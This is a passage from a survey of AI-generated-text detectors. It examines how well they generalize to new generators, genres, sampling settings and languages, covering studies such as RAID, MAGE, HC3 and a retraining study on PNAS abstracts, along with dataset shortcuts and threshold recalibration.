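*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 existing detectors with a benchmark of more than 6 million texts from 11 models in eight genres. The benchmark also varies the sampling settings, including a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared in the text. Adding this penalty lowered the detectors' recall by up to 38 points at an FPR of 5%. Text from greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, was easier to detect than randomly sampled text.

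Some detectors caught all of the AI-generated text in one test and almost none in another. On news articles, the zero-shot detector Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral, a smaller open model, wrote with random sampling and a repetition penalty. The model and the settings both changed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

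Sampling settings matter less when text comes from a chatbot's website, where users usually can't change them. Among the models in RAID, only the open ones offered a repetition penalty of this kind, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models accepted only the default temperature when Nakajima and Mizuno used them. The settings remain a problem with open models that people run themselves.

### Larger models and unrelated models

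Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, kept the sampling rule fixed and changed the model. They had 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, continue the first 20 tokens of human news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They then trained an ELECTRA detector on each generator's text and measured the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy on N of a detector trained on N − accuracy on N of a detector trained on M

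If a detector trained on GPT-4's text is 94% accurate on GPT-4's text and one trained on GPT-3's text is 90% accurate on the same text, the gap is 4 points. Comparing detectors on the same text removes the effect of some generators being harder to detect than others.

Detectors trained on one model's text did nearly as well on text from a somewhat larger model as detectors trained on the larger model's own text. On news, the gap was 3.6 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, zero from GPT-Neo 1.3B to GPT-Neo 2.7B, and −1.1 from LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 13B, where a negative gap means that the detector trained on the smaller model did better. Each gap was larger in the opposite direction, ranging from 1.2 to 5.5 points. Pu and colleagues suspect that smaller models make similar mistakes to their larger relatives but a wider range of them, so a detector trained on the smaller model sees more kinds of mistakes.

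OpenAI found the reverse with GPT-2, where detectors trained on small versions did worse on large ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's models differed in size by a factor of up to 12, while most of Pu and colleagues' pairs differed by a factor of about two. Pu and colleagues also used only 1,000 texts in each test, so a gap of a point or two could be chance.

Leaving out whole families lowered accuracy far more. A detector trained on a mixture of all 13 generators was 88.2% accurate on GPT-4's news. When Pu and colleagues removed GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B from the training texts, accuracy on GPT-4 was still 84.6%, because GPT-3 remained. When they removed GPT-3 as well as GPT-4, it fell to 42.7%. On film reviews, removing both GPT models lowered accuracy on GPT-4 from 94.4% to 62.8%. But removing both LLaMA models lowered accuracy on LLaMA's news by less than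 4 points, so an unfamiliar family isn't always a problem.

A majority vote of all 13 specialised detectors was 50.6% accurate on news written by GPT-4, about the same as guessing. Most of the detectors failed to recognise GPT-4's text, and they outvoted the few that did.

### Why post-training may matter more than size

Pu and colleagues explain the link between GPT-3 and GPT-4 by noting that one company made both. Post-training is another possible explanation. GPT-4 and the version of GPT-3 they used, text-davinci-003, had both been through post-training, while the other 11 generators were base models. Removing both from the mixture therefore removed every example of post-trained text, which could be why the detector failed.

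RAID includes base and chat versions of the same models, which makes it easier to separate the two explanations. The table shows the share of AI texts that four detectors caught at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%.

| Generator | RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT | Binoculars | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.3% | 36.7% | 68.9% | 38.8% |
| ChatGPT | 53.7% | 66.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
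| GPT-4 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 47.6% | 17.7% | 62.3% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 60.5% | 69.9% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MPT 30B, base | 52.6% | 17.8% | 45.2% | 24.8% |
| MPT 30B, chat | 41.6% | 53.3% | 70.8% | 85.9% |

The detector trained on ChatGPT caught 17.7% of texts from the base version of Mistral and 69.9% from the chat version, although the two models are the same size and come from the same company. It also did better on Mistral's chat model than on GPT-4, although OpenAI made both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPTZero shows the same pattern even more strongly. Its developers have not published its training data, but Dugan and colleagues argue that one can roughly infer the data from such a pattern.

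Chat text may also be easier to catch regardless of what the detector was trained on. Binoculars, which doesn't learn from labelled texts, also caught far more chat text than base text. The detector trained on GPT-2, a base model, did better on Mistral's chat version than on its base version, but worse on MPT's chat version. Post-training narrows a model's style, as an earlier section described, and a narrow style is easier for any detector to recognise. I think post-training probably matters more than model size, although none of these studies varied both in one experiment.

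Chat models from different companies may also resemble one another because developers train some of them on the output of others. Desai and colleagues suggest this as a reason leading chatbots usually mistake Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models for GPT. If so, the company that made a model does not reliably predict whether a detector will recognise its text.

### Contests with hidden test generators

Contest organisers can keep the test generator secret so that entrants can't prepare for it. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) describes one such contest, which extended earlier collections such as M4, a set of about 122,000 texts from several generators, genres and languages. In the English track, the training texts came from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit, arXiv and peer reviews, and the AI half came from GPT-3, ChatGPT, Cohere and Dolly-v2. Entrants also received some text from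 another model, BLOOMz, for checking their systems. The test used student essays and added GPT-4 to the generators, and entrants did not know about either change beforehand.

The organisers' baseline was 88.47% accurate, and only 15 of about 125 teams beat it. The winning team, Genaios, reached 96.88%. It used four Llama 2 models to compute the probability and entropy of each token, then trained a small transformer on these sequences, a method similar to the one that won AuTexTification.

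The published precision and recall show that most teams failed by flagging unfamiliar human writing, not by missing text from an unfamiliar generator. The middle-ranked team caught 99.4% of the AI texts, but its precision of 68% implies that it flagged about 51% of the human essays. The winner flagged about 4% and the baseline about 7%. GPT-4 wrote only a sixth of the AI essays, and the genre changed at the same time, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of GPT-4 alone.

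The multilingual track has the same difficulty. Entrants trained on English, Chinese, Urdu, Bulgarian and Indonesian, and the test was in English, Arabic, German and Italian. The baseline scored 80.89% and the winner, USTC-BUPT, scored 95.99%. Its system identified the language, then used Llama 2's internal vectors for English and a fine-tuned multilingual model for the rest. Italian was a surprise language, and its AI texts came from Llama 2, which had not generated any of the training texts. Genaios, the winner in English, came 35th in the multilingual track with 75.67%.

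### A contest with known generators

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the RAID benchmark to find out whether one detector could cover many known sources at once. The organisers told entrants in advance which generators, genres, sampling settings and kinds of alteration would appear, and withheld only particular documents.

The best entry on the RAID benchmark, from the company Leidos, caught 99.4% of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 5%, and Pangram's caught 99.3%. Binoculars, which had not trained on RAID, caught 79.0%, and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector caught 55.7%. Leidos used DistilRoBERTa, a compressed encoder much smaller than the RoBERTa-large in OpenAI's detector, so its advantage came from its training texts, not the size of its encoder.

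Knowing the alterations in advance helped contest entrants just as much. RAID alters texts in 11 ways, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, swapping in synonyms, or paraphrasing. In the original RAID study, lookalike letters cut the share of texts that the commercial detector Originality caught from 85.0% to 9.3%, but barely changed GPTZero's detection rate. Synonyms cut Binoculars' rate from 79.6% to 43.5%, but raised the GPT-2 detector's from 56.7% to 79.4%. The synonyms came from BERT, a model from the same period as GPT-2, so they probably made the texts more like that detector's training data. In the contest, where entrants had the code for every alteration, the best two teams caught 97.7% of the altered texts.

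These scores have two weaknesses. First, every AI recipe in RAID had numbered steps and no human recipe did, so a detector could tell them apart by the numbering. When the organisers removed the worst of these clues and retrained a RoBERTa, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They have not established how much such clues contributed to the high scores. Second, the organisers warn that good results on known generators do not imply good results on unseen ones, and all of RAID's generators came out in 2023 or earlier.

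### Models released after the detector

A contest with known generators measures how well a detector recognises text from existing models. Anyone who uses a detector on new documents also needs to know how well it works on text from a model that has just come out.

Some benchmarks approximate this with successive versions of one model. EvoBench, which *WaveDetect* (2026) uses for testing, includes several dated versions each of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. The detector is trained once, on the earliest version in each family. Nakajima and Mizuno instead imitated an institution that keeps retraining its detector. They took 4,000 abstracts published before 2019 in the scientific journal *PNAS* and used 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dated June 2023 to August 2026. Each model condensed every abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from them. Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned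 RoBERTa on the results, repeated every experiment with ten random splits of the papers, and set each threshold on separate human abstracts to give an FPR of 1%.

A detector trained on text from the model it was tested on caught a median of 99.9% of that model's text. Training on all of a company's models up to and including the one being tested gave 99.3%. RoBERTa can therefore learn to recognise text from even the newest models if it is trained on examples. The table shows the results for detectors trained without examples from the model being tested.

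| Detector trained on | Tested on | Months between models | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | 23 | 86% |
| All OpenAI models before GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4 | 26.6% |
| All Meta models before Muse-Glimmer | Muse-Glimmer | 16 | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 33 | 0.2% |
| Any GPT-5.6 model | GPT-4 | 36 | at most 0.2% |

(Where the training texts came from several models, the months run from the latest of them.)

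Time alone doesn't explain these results. A detector trained on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still worked nearly two years later, whereas one trained on OpenAI's models failed on GPT-5, four months after the previous release. GPT-5 was the first of the OpenAI models in the study to generate hidden reasoning before answering. That may have changed its writing, but GPT-5 also differs from its predecessor in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Temperature was 1.0 for both GPT-5 and its predecessor, so it isn't the cause.

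Training on text from more companies' models did not help either. A detector trained on all 11 models in the study released before GPT-5 caught 26.7% of GPT-5's texts, compared with 26.6% for one trained only on OpenAI's models.

Nakajima and Mizuno found that differences in vocabulary predicted most of the failures. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of two models, P and Q:

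JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is the average of the two sets of frequencies, and D measures how far each set is from that average. The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two models have no words in common. If one model always wrote "show" and another wrote "show" and "demonstrate" equally often, their divergence would be 0.31. Across the 253 pairs of models, detectors transferred less well when the divergence was larger (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two models furthest in vocabulary from any predecessor at the same company. A simpler detector that used only word frequencies failed to transfer between the same generations of models, so RoBERTa's design isn't the cause.

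Rewritten abstracts are a hard case because the ideas and many of the details come from a person. Even so, detectors trained on a model's text were almost perfect on its abstracts, so the failures come from missing training examples rather than a lack of evidence in the text. The study covered only English abstracts from one journal and did not include Claude or Gemini.

### Commercial detectors and new models

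Companies that sell detectors train them on many more texts, but these detectors also miss text from new models. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, but it labelled only 34% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as AI or AI-assisted.

Nakajima and Mizuno ran the same version of Pangram (3.3.2) on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of their 23 models. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but labelled about a third of the rewritten ones as fully human. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's abstracts and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram's miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date. *LLMTrace* (2025) similarly found that newer generators were no harder to detect than older ones, and that its detectors did worst on text from small, old models that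 were scarce in their training data.

Pangram still used version 3.3.2 by default in September, a month after Muse-Glimmer came out, and retired it at the end of that month. Its successor, Pangram 4.1, looks much better in the tests by Desai and colleagues, but they did not score it on human texts that a model had rewritten, the kind of text that version 3.3.2 missed. The two sets of results therefore can't show how much the newer version improved on such text.

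General chatbots used as detectors seem to lose less accuracy when new models are released. Desai and colleagues found that the chatbots' accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after their training data ended than on older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model tested, the leading chatbots agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because Pangram and the chatbots could both fail to detect text from the same new model.

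### How often does a detector need retraining?

Nakajima and Mizuno recommend testing a detector whenever a new model appears. A fixed schedule works poorly because a detector can stay good for two years or fail in four months. A sample of the new model's text is enough to measure how far its vocabulary has shifted, and a large shift is a sign that the detector needs new training texts.

Detector retraining lags behind model releases because developers can't generate examples from a model before they have access to it. Ren and colleagues point out that collecting the examples and training on them is slow, while users can switch to the new model on the day it comes out. People who use a detector also don't tell its developers which submitted texts were really AI-generated, so the developers can't use those texts as ordinary labelled training data.

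Updating a detector can also make it worse at recognising text from older models. In 41 of 104 pairs of models from the same company, the detector trained on the later model caught fewer than half of the earlier model's texts. Old models stay in use and old documents stay in circulation, so a developer who replaces the training texts instead of adding to them can leave the detector missing text it still needs to catch.

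Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's texts and a higher share of every other model's, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. The figure would have been 20.6% if the detectors had each wrongly flagged 1% of them independently. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's texts, even though its training data included texts from that model. Giving it many more training texts did not fix this. With a stricter joint threshold, the 23 detectors flagged human abstracts at the same rate as the single detector and still missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's texts. A later section covers training methods that try to do better.

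The human texts in the training data also become outdated. Developers like to use texts from before ChatGPT because they can be sure that no chatbot helped write them, but people's writing changes. Ren and colleagues tested a method that uses word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-written sentences in a collection. When trained on human abstracts from 2010, it estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in arXiv abstracts from 2020, although the true share was close to zero. Recent human text would fix this, but developers collecting it in 2026 have to make sure that people wrote it, which may mean paying writers and checking how they work.

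## Does a detector work on a genre it was not trained on, and why does it fail?

A new genre changes both the human and the AI texts that a detector has to classify, whereas a new generator changes only the AI texts. The change in the human texts causes most of the drop in accuracy. In the SemEval contest, for example, the middle-ranked team's detector flagged about half of the human essays as AI-generated, and essays were a genre it had not trained on. In the AuTexTification contest, RoBERTa did little better than guessing on the two genres it had not trained on.

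### Unseen generators and unseen genres in MAGE

The *MAGE* benchmark (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of change. Its human texts come from ten existing collections, covering opinions, news, answers to questions, stories, everyday reasoning, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific writing. For the machine texts, 27 language models from seven families continued the first 30 words of each human text. OpenAI's models also wrote from a topic alone, and from a topic plus a description of the source, such as BBC news. The full benchmark has 447,674 texts, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which still uses it to test new detectors.

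Li and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder built for long inputs, because it did better than BERT and RoBERTa in their trials. They tested it on unseen generators by leaving one family of models out of the training texts at a time, and on unseen genres by leaving out one of the ten collections at a time. The genre test is easier than it sounds because two of the collections are news, so the detector still trains on news when one of them is left out. They also built a harder test from four new collections, with AI texts by GPT-4, and a version of it in which GPT-3.5 had paraphrased the texts. Paraphrased human texts counted as AI.

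The table gives Longformer's AUROC and its error rates at two thresholds, the default and one that Li and colleagues set using a little data from the new source.

| Test | AUROC | FPR | TPR | FPR after reset | TPR after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar genres and generators | 0.99 | 17.2% | 98.3% | – | – |
| Unseen generators | 0.95 | 16.7% | 89.9% | 13.9% | 89.2% |
| Unseen genres | 0.93 | 62.0% | 98.8% | 17.1% | 80.5% |
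| Unseen genres, text by GPT-4 | 0.94 | 47.5% | 99.1% | 11.2% | 84.1% |
| The same, paraphrased | 0.75 | 47.8% | 81.7% | 11.2% | 37.1% |

Longformer flagged 62% of the human texts from unseen genres as AI-generated, but its false positive rate did not change with unseen generators. The AUROCs are almost the same in the two cases, so comparing them alone does not show this difference.

A false positive rate of 17% on familiar text is already very high. This is probably partly because 71% of the training texts were AI-generated, according to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). A classifier trained on that mix learns that AI text is about 2.4 times as common as human text, so it tends to label text as AI when the evidence is balanced.

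Li and colleagues reset the thresholds using only 0.1% of the texts from each left-out collection, which in one case meant four texts. They then averaged the ten detectors' thresholds and used the average for every genre. This cut the FPR on unseen genres from 62% to 17%, but the detectors missed about a fifth of the AI texts.

Simpler detectors separated human from AI text poorly on unseen genres, so changing the decision threshold would not fix them. A classifier based on word statistics and one based on GLTR's token ranks each had an AUROC of 0.72.

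### A shifted threshold and a lost ranking

An invented detector shows why a reset helps in some cases and not in others. Suppose its scores for human texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0, 1), and its scores for AI texts follow N(3, 1). A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the human texts and catches 75% of the AI texts. The gap between a random AI score and a random human score averages 3, with a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is

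Φ(3/√2) = 0.98

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Now suppose that a new genre raises every score by 1, perhaps because its texts are more formal. The human scores then follow N(1, 1), so the threshold of 2.33 is only 1.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the FPR rises to 9%. The AUROC is still 0.98, because adding the same amount to every score does not change their ranking. Raising the threshold by 1 restores the original performance exactly.

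In a different genre, human scores might rise by 2 while AI scores stay the same. The two curves then overlap heavily, and the AUROC falls to 0.76. A threshold of 4.33 brings the FPR back to 1%, but the detector catches only 9% of the AI texts.

| Genre | Human scores | AI scores | AUROC | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 | Threshold for 1% FPR | TPR there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training genre | N(0, 1) | N(3, 1) | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 2.33 | 75% |
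| All scores up by 1 | N(1, 1) | N(4, 1) | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 3.33 | 75% |
| Human scores up by 2 | N(2, 1) | N(3, 1) | 0.76 | 37% | 75% | 4.33 | 9% |

Longformer failed on unseen genres mostly because the right decision threshold had shifted. On paraphrased text, it lost much of its ability to rank AI texts above human ones, so resetting the threshold reduced the false positive rate but left the detector catching only 37% of the AI texts.

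The fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.93 on unseen genres matters more than it appears to. If the scores for human and AI texts followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 41% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%, down from about 83%.

### Which genres transfer to others?

How well a detector works on a new genre depends heavily on the genre it was trained on. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth fine-tuned separate detectors on scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions, then tested each one on the other genres with the same generator. All were nearly perfect on their own genre. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, while those trained on reviews or answers did better.

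Studies disagree about which genres are best to train on. *M4* (2023) found that Reddit posts were the best training texts for other genres and that WikiHow articles were the hardest to classify. Among Chinese texts, *C-ReD* (2026) found that answers to questions transferred better than film reviews. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), also on Chinese, a detector trained on answers averaged 79.9% on other genres but only 61.8% on legal text, whereas one trained on news averaged 87.5%. Collections that share a label such as "question answering" differ a lot, so it is hard to predict from the label what a detector will learn.

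Transfer can also be better in one direction than the other. In C-HAT-Bench, detectors trained on other genres did worst on literature, averaging 78.2%, but a detector trained on literature averaged 85.4% on the other genres. One plausible reason is that literary writing is varied, which makes it hard to classify but also stops a detector trained on it from relying on a narrow clue.

Xia and colleagues tried to explain the failures with 80 linguistic features. For each one, they measured how the gap between human and AI text changed from the training genre to the test genre, and whether larger changes went with lower accuracy. Passive verbs, which are common in abstracts, had one of the strongest correlations, but it was only about 0.3, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. None of the 80 features remained significant after a correction for testing so many, so no single grammatical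 feature seems to be responsible.

Some results are much more encouraging. *G3Detector* (2023) reports accuracy above 99% on legal and medical text for a RoBERTa trained on neither. But that figure covers only machine-generated texts, and a detector can catch nearly all of those while also flagging many human ones. Longformer caught 98.8% of the AI texts from MAGE's unseen genres.

Baidya and colleagues avoided this problem by using AUROC. They trained detectors on one of two collections of questions and answers and tested them on the other, so the genre stayed roughly the same while the source and the generator changed. Every kind of detector lost between 5 and 30 points. In the direction they report in most detail, AUROC was 0.966 for RoBERTa, 0.904 for boosted trees with style and predictability features, and 0.634 for a random forest with simpler features.

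A detector can also fail by missing AI text. *SynSciPass* (2022) tested a detector of machine-written scientific text on passages from a different database, where the machine texts were translations from Spanish. The detector's F1 score was 52%, mostly because it missed the translations. Machine translations differ from the detector's training text in more than genre, so only part of this failure is due to the new source.

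### Shortcuts in the training data

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to who wrote the text. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If every human text in a collection came from a cooking forum and every AI text was about finance, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising recipes. Most collections avoid such an obvious difference by having the generator write on the same topics as the people, but differences in length, formatting and prompts often remain.

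The Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3) is a good example. For *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 24,322 English questions that people had already answered on Reddit's "Explain like I'm five" forum, medical and financial sites, and elsewhere. They put the same questions to ChatGPT through its website. The English part of the corpus contains 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers, and there is a smaller Chinese part. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the English answers had an F1 score of 99.8 out of 100.

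The two sets of answers differed in length as well as authorship. ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words and people's averaged 143, and on one set of factual questions the averages were 132 and 35. Each side also had its own stock phrases, such as "AI assistant" for ChatGPT and "Nope" for people. The phrases mattered little, since RoBERTa's score hardly changed when Guo and colleagues deleted the sentences containing them.

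The human answers in HC3 also had stray spaces before their punctuation marks. *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) describes a rule that labels a sentence human if it contains a space followed by a full stop. On single sentences from HC3, this rule had an F1 score of 82.1, while the RoBERTa that Guo and colleagues trained on whole answers scored 81.9. A RoBERTa trained on sentences scored 98.4, so single sentences do contain usable evidence, though some of it may be the same stray spaces. When Schoenegger and colleagues used HC3 to test explanation methods, they dropped two of its five English parts because leftovers from web crawling made the human texts trivial to identify.

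Other benchmarks have similar flaws. The human abstracts in M4 kept the line breaks of their source files, while the AI abstracts had none. According to *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the AI ones. A detector that only checks for a double space is therefore 99% accurate on the abstracts in the SemEval-2024 contest, which reused this data. The organisers of a follow-up contest in 2025 removed the difference in double spaces, but 91% of the human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26% of the AI ones.

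This may explain one of the worst failures on record. In *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024) tested a RoBERTa detector trained on M4's abstracts. Its macro-F1 was 0.99 on similar texts but 0.33 on IDMGSP, which is also a collection of scientific abstracts. A program that gives every text the same label would score 0.33 on a balanced test. In a SHAP analysis, punctuation and whitespace were among the detector's most important inputs. The line-break pattern is reversed in IDMGSP, at least in its introductions, where 24% of the machine texts have line breaks and none of the human texts do. A detector that had learned to treat line breaks as a sign of a human author would label all of those human texts as AI.

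Developers can remove formatting clues before training. For example, *GPT-Sentinel* (2023) replaced curly quotation marks, which ChatGPT used and the human texts did not, and deleted surplus blank lines.

Prompts also leave clues in the text, and these are harder to remove. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, had ChatGPT answer the same questions with different instructions and fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on the answers to each. The detector trained on answers to a plain request had an F1 score of 0.64 on answers to a prompt that added "Explain like I am five". The detector trained on the "Explain like I am five" answers scored 0.89 on the plain ones. Accuracy on human text stayed close to 100%, so nearly all the errors were AI texts that the detectors missed.

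Xu and colleagues found that detectors generalised best when the AI texts in their training data were close to human writing. If the AI texts are formal and the human texts casual, a detector can succeed by measuring formality, and it then misses casual AI text. When the AI and human texts are more alike, the detector has fewer easy differences to learn.

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, looked for flawed datasets more systematically. They fine-tuned a multilingual DeBERTa on each of 18 datasets and tested it on texts from the same one. F1 scores ranged from 0.765 on a Russian contest to 0.998 on HC3, with MAGE at 0.835. They also swapped most words for synonyms, or shuffled the sentences, and measured how far each text's vector moved. They argue that in a good dataset, the vectors of human and AI texts should move about equally. HC3 had the second-largest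 gap on the synonym test. They conclude that every dataset fails at least one check. But a real trace of AI authorship could also make the vectors move by different amounts, so these checks can't distinguish a flawed dataset from one whose AI texts are simply recognisable.

Cleaner data would not solve the whole problem. Xia and colleagues removed headings, lists, stray symbols and openings like "Certainly!" from their AI texts, and asked the generators to match the length of the human ones. Accuracy still fell to 57% between abstracts and news. Some of what separates human from AI writing seems to be specific to a genre. Li and colleagues found support for this in MAGE, where human and AI texts within one genre differed clearly in things like how often they mentioned dates, and the differences shrank as more genres and generators went into the mix. (A later section covers training methods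 that discourage shortcuts.)

### Plain and predictable writing

How easy a text is to read also affects a detector's errors. Doughman and colleagues trained a logistic regression on GLTR's features of scientific abstracts and applied it to school essays. They sorted the essays by Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based mainly on the length of sentences and words. The classifier made very few errors on the hardest essays. It missed more AI essays as the reading got easier, and it often mislabelled human essays at every level.

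Doughman and colleagues warn that detectors are especially weak on simple writing such as school assignments. The warning is reasonable, but this evidence for it is thin because it comes from one small classifier trained only on abstracts. Abstracts are hard to read, so an easy essay differed from the training data in both genre and difficulty. Some of their other results for groups of texts also look worse than they are. They report that the F1 score for human texts fell to zero in some groups, such as the texts with the most named entities. But the score is automatically zero in any group that contains no human texts, and they note that this was true of the group with the highest share of nouns.

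MAGE provides better evidence that detectors are prone to flag predictable human writing as AI-generated. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of each text with a Longformer that had not been fine-tuned. The human texts that the detector wrongly flagged had much lower perplexity than the ones it recognised, and were about as predictable as the AI texts it caught. Wrongly flagged human texts were most common in a set of short everyday stories and two sets of news, all of which had low perplexity on average.

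Unlike a stray space, predictability does separate AI text from human text in many genres. But a detector that relies on it will still flag human writing that uses common words and conventional phrases. Technical writing has the same problem, and *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* traces some of its false positives to specialised texts with a narrow vocabulary.

### What recalibration can repair

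When a detector still ranks AI texts above human ones in a new genre, a new threshold can restore the false positive rate. Setting it requires only human texts from that genre, because the false positive rate doesn't depend on AI texts. Nakajima and Mizuno used 30,925 human abstracts to set theirs.

The number of human texts needed to set a threshold depends on the target FPR. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only if it can expect at least 25 false positives among the texts used to choose it, so each genre with its own threshold needs 500 human texts for an FPR of 5% and 2,500 for an FPR of 1%. A handful of texts cannot establish an FPR of 1%. Li and colleagues corrected a gross error in one collection with only four, but they aimed to balance false positives against false negatives, and the reset detector still flagged 17% of human texts.

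A threshold set on one collection may not hold on the next. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set a threshold for each of eight detectors so that it flagged at most 5% of the human texts in one benchmark. On another benchmark, the same thresholds flagged between 3.9% and 30.2% of human texts. A seller's claim of a 5% false positive rate therefore applies to the texts it was measured on, and a buyer who works with other texts has to measure the rate again. Buyers often can't do this. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) keeps one threshold fixed across all its tests because the user of a detector may have no labelled texts from the new source.

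The right threshold also varies with length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) took a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR on 200-token texts and applied it to human texts of 10 tokens. Binoculars flagged 29% of them, and a detector based on plain log-probability flagged 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average FPR back to 5%. Even then, none of the three detectors tested caught 80% of the AI texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

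Resetting a detector's threshold does not help when its scores contain almost no information about whether a text is AI-generated. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested detectors on messages about disasters, after resetting their thresholds on disaster messages for a false positive rate of 5%. The best of 14 set-ups caught 3.6% of the AI messages and flagged 5.5% of the human ones, which is worse than flagging messages at random.

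A detector that no longer ranks AI texts above human ones in a new genre must be retrained on both human and AI texts from that genre. Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, measured how many texts that takes. They imagined an attacker using GPT-2 to fake scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical ones. The defender has no access to the attacker's generator, so they train a substitute GPT-2 on abstracts from another database. They then fine-tune RoBERTa on real abstracts and the substitute's fakes, and fine-tune it again on a few abstracts from the target domain that an expert has labelled.

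Without labelled abstracts from the target generator, the best accuracy was 67%. The substitute generator also wrote about biomedicine in practically the same genre, but the two generators were trained on different databases and ran at different temperatures. The table shows the results after the defender added 100 labelled abstracts.

| Substitute texts used first | Substitute wrote biomedicine | Substitute wrote physics |
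|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 62% |

Adding more substitute text helped up to a point and then made detection worse, especially when the text was from the wrong subject. A detector trained heavily on physics apparently becomes too specialised for 100 labelled abstracts to correct. An encoder with extra pretraining on scientific writing recovered better. It reached 91% with 100 labelled abstracts when the substitute text was on biomedicine, but needed 500 to do as well when the text was on physics.

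An accuracy of 91% is still far too low to justify accusing anyone, and GPT-2 is an old and weak generator. But building a detector has become easier in one respect, because most people who fake text now use chatbots that the detector's builders can use too. A journal or school can generate the AI half of its training texts in an afternoon. The human half has to come from its own genre and is now harder to collect.

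## Does a detector work in other languages and for second-language writers?

A detector fine-tuned on English news has no labelled examples of Polish news, where almost every word is different, but it can still work if its encoder learned Polish during pretraining. People who write English as a second language use words that appear in the training texts, but they may use a narrower range of them than the native speakers who wrote those texts. This can make their writing more predictable, and detectors tend to flag predictable human writing as AI-generated.

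### How one encoder handles a hundred languages

BERT and RoBERTa were trained mainly on English text. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in blanks in text from 100 languages. It uses the same weights and tokeniser for every language, and its vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens, compared with BERT's 30,000. Its input doesn't include a language label.

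Sharing weights across languages tends to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Digits, names, punctuation and words like "radio" appear in many languages, and words that mean the same thing tend to have similar neighbours. A model trained to fill blanks in both English and Spanish needs less capacity if it gives "dog" and "perro" similar vectors.

A multilingual model gives a text and its translation similar vectors, which can help a detector trained on English work in other languages. Fine-tuning on English trains the classification layer to separate AI from human text along a direction in the vector space. If AI authorship shifts the vectors of Spanish texts in roughly the same direction, the layer also works on Spanish, with no Spanish training texts. But translations have similar vectors because they share a meaning, while the traces a language model leaves are largely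 stylistic and may not line up as well across languages.

For a model of fixed size, adding languages improved results on those with little text up to a point, after which overall performance fell.

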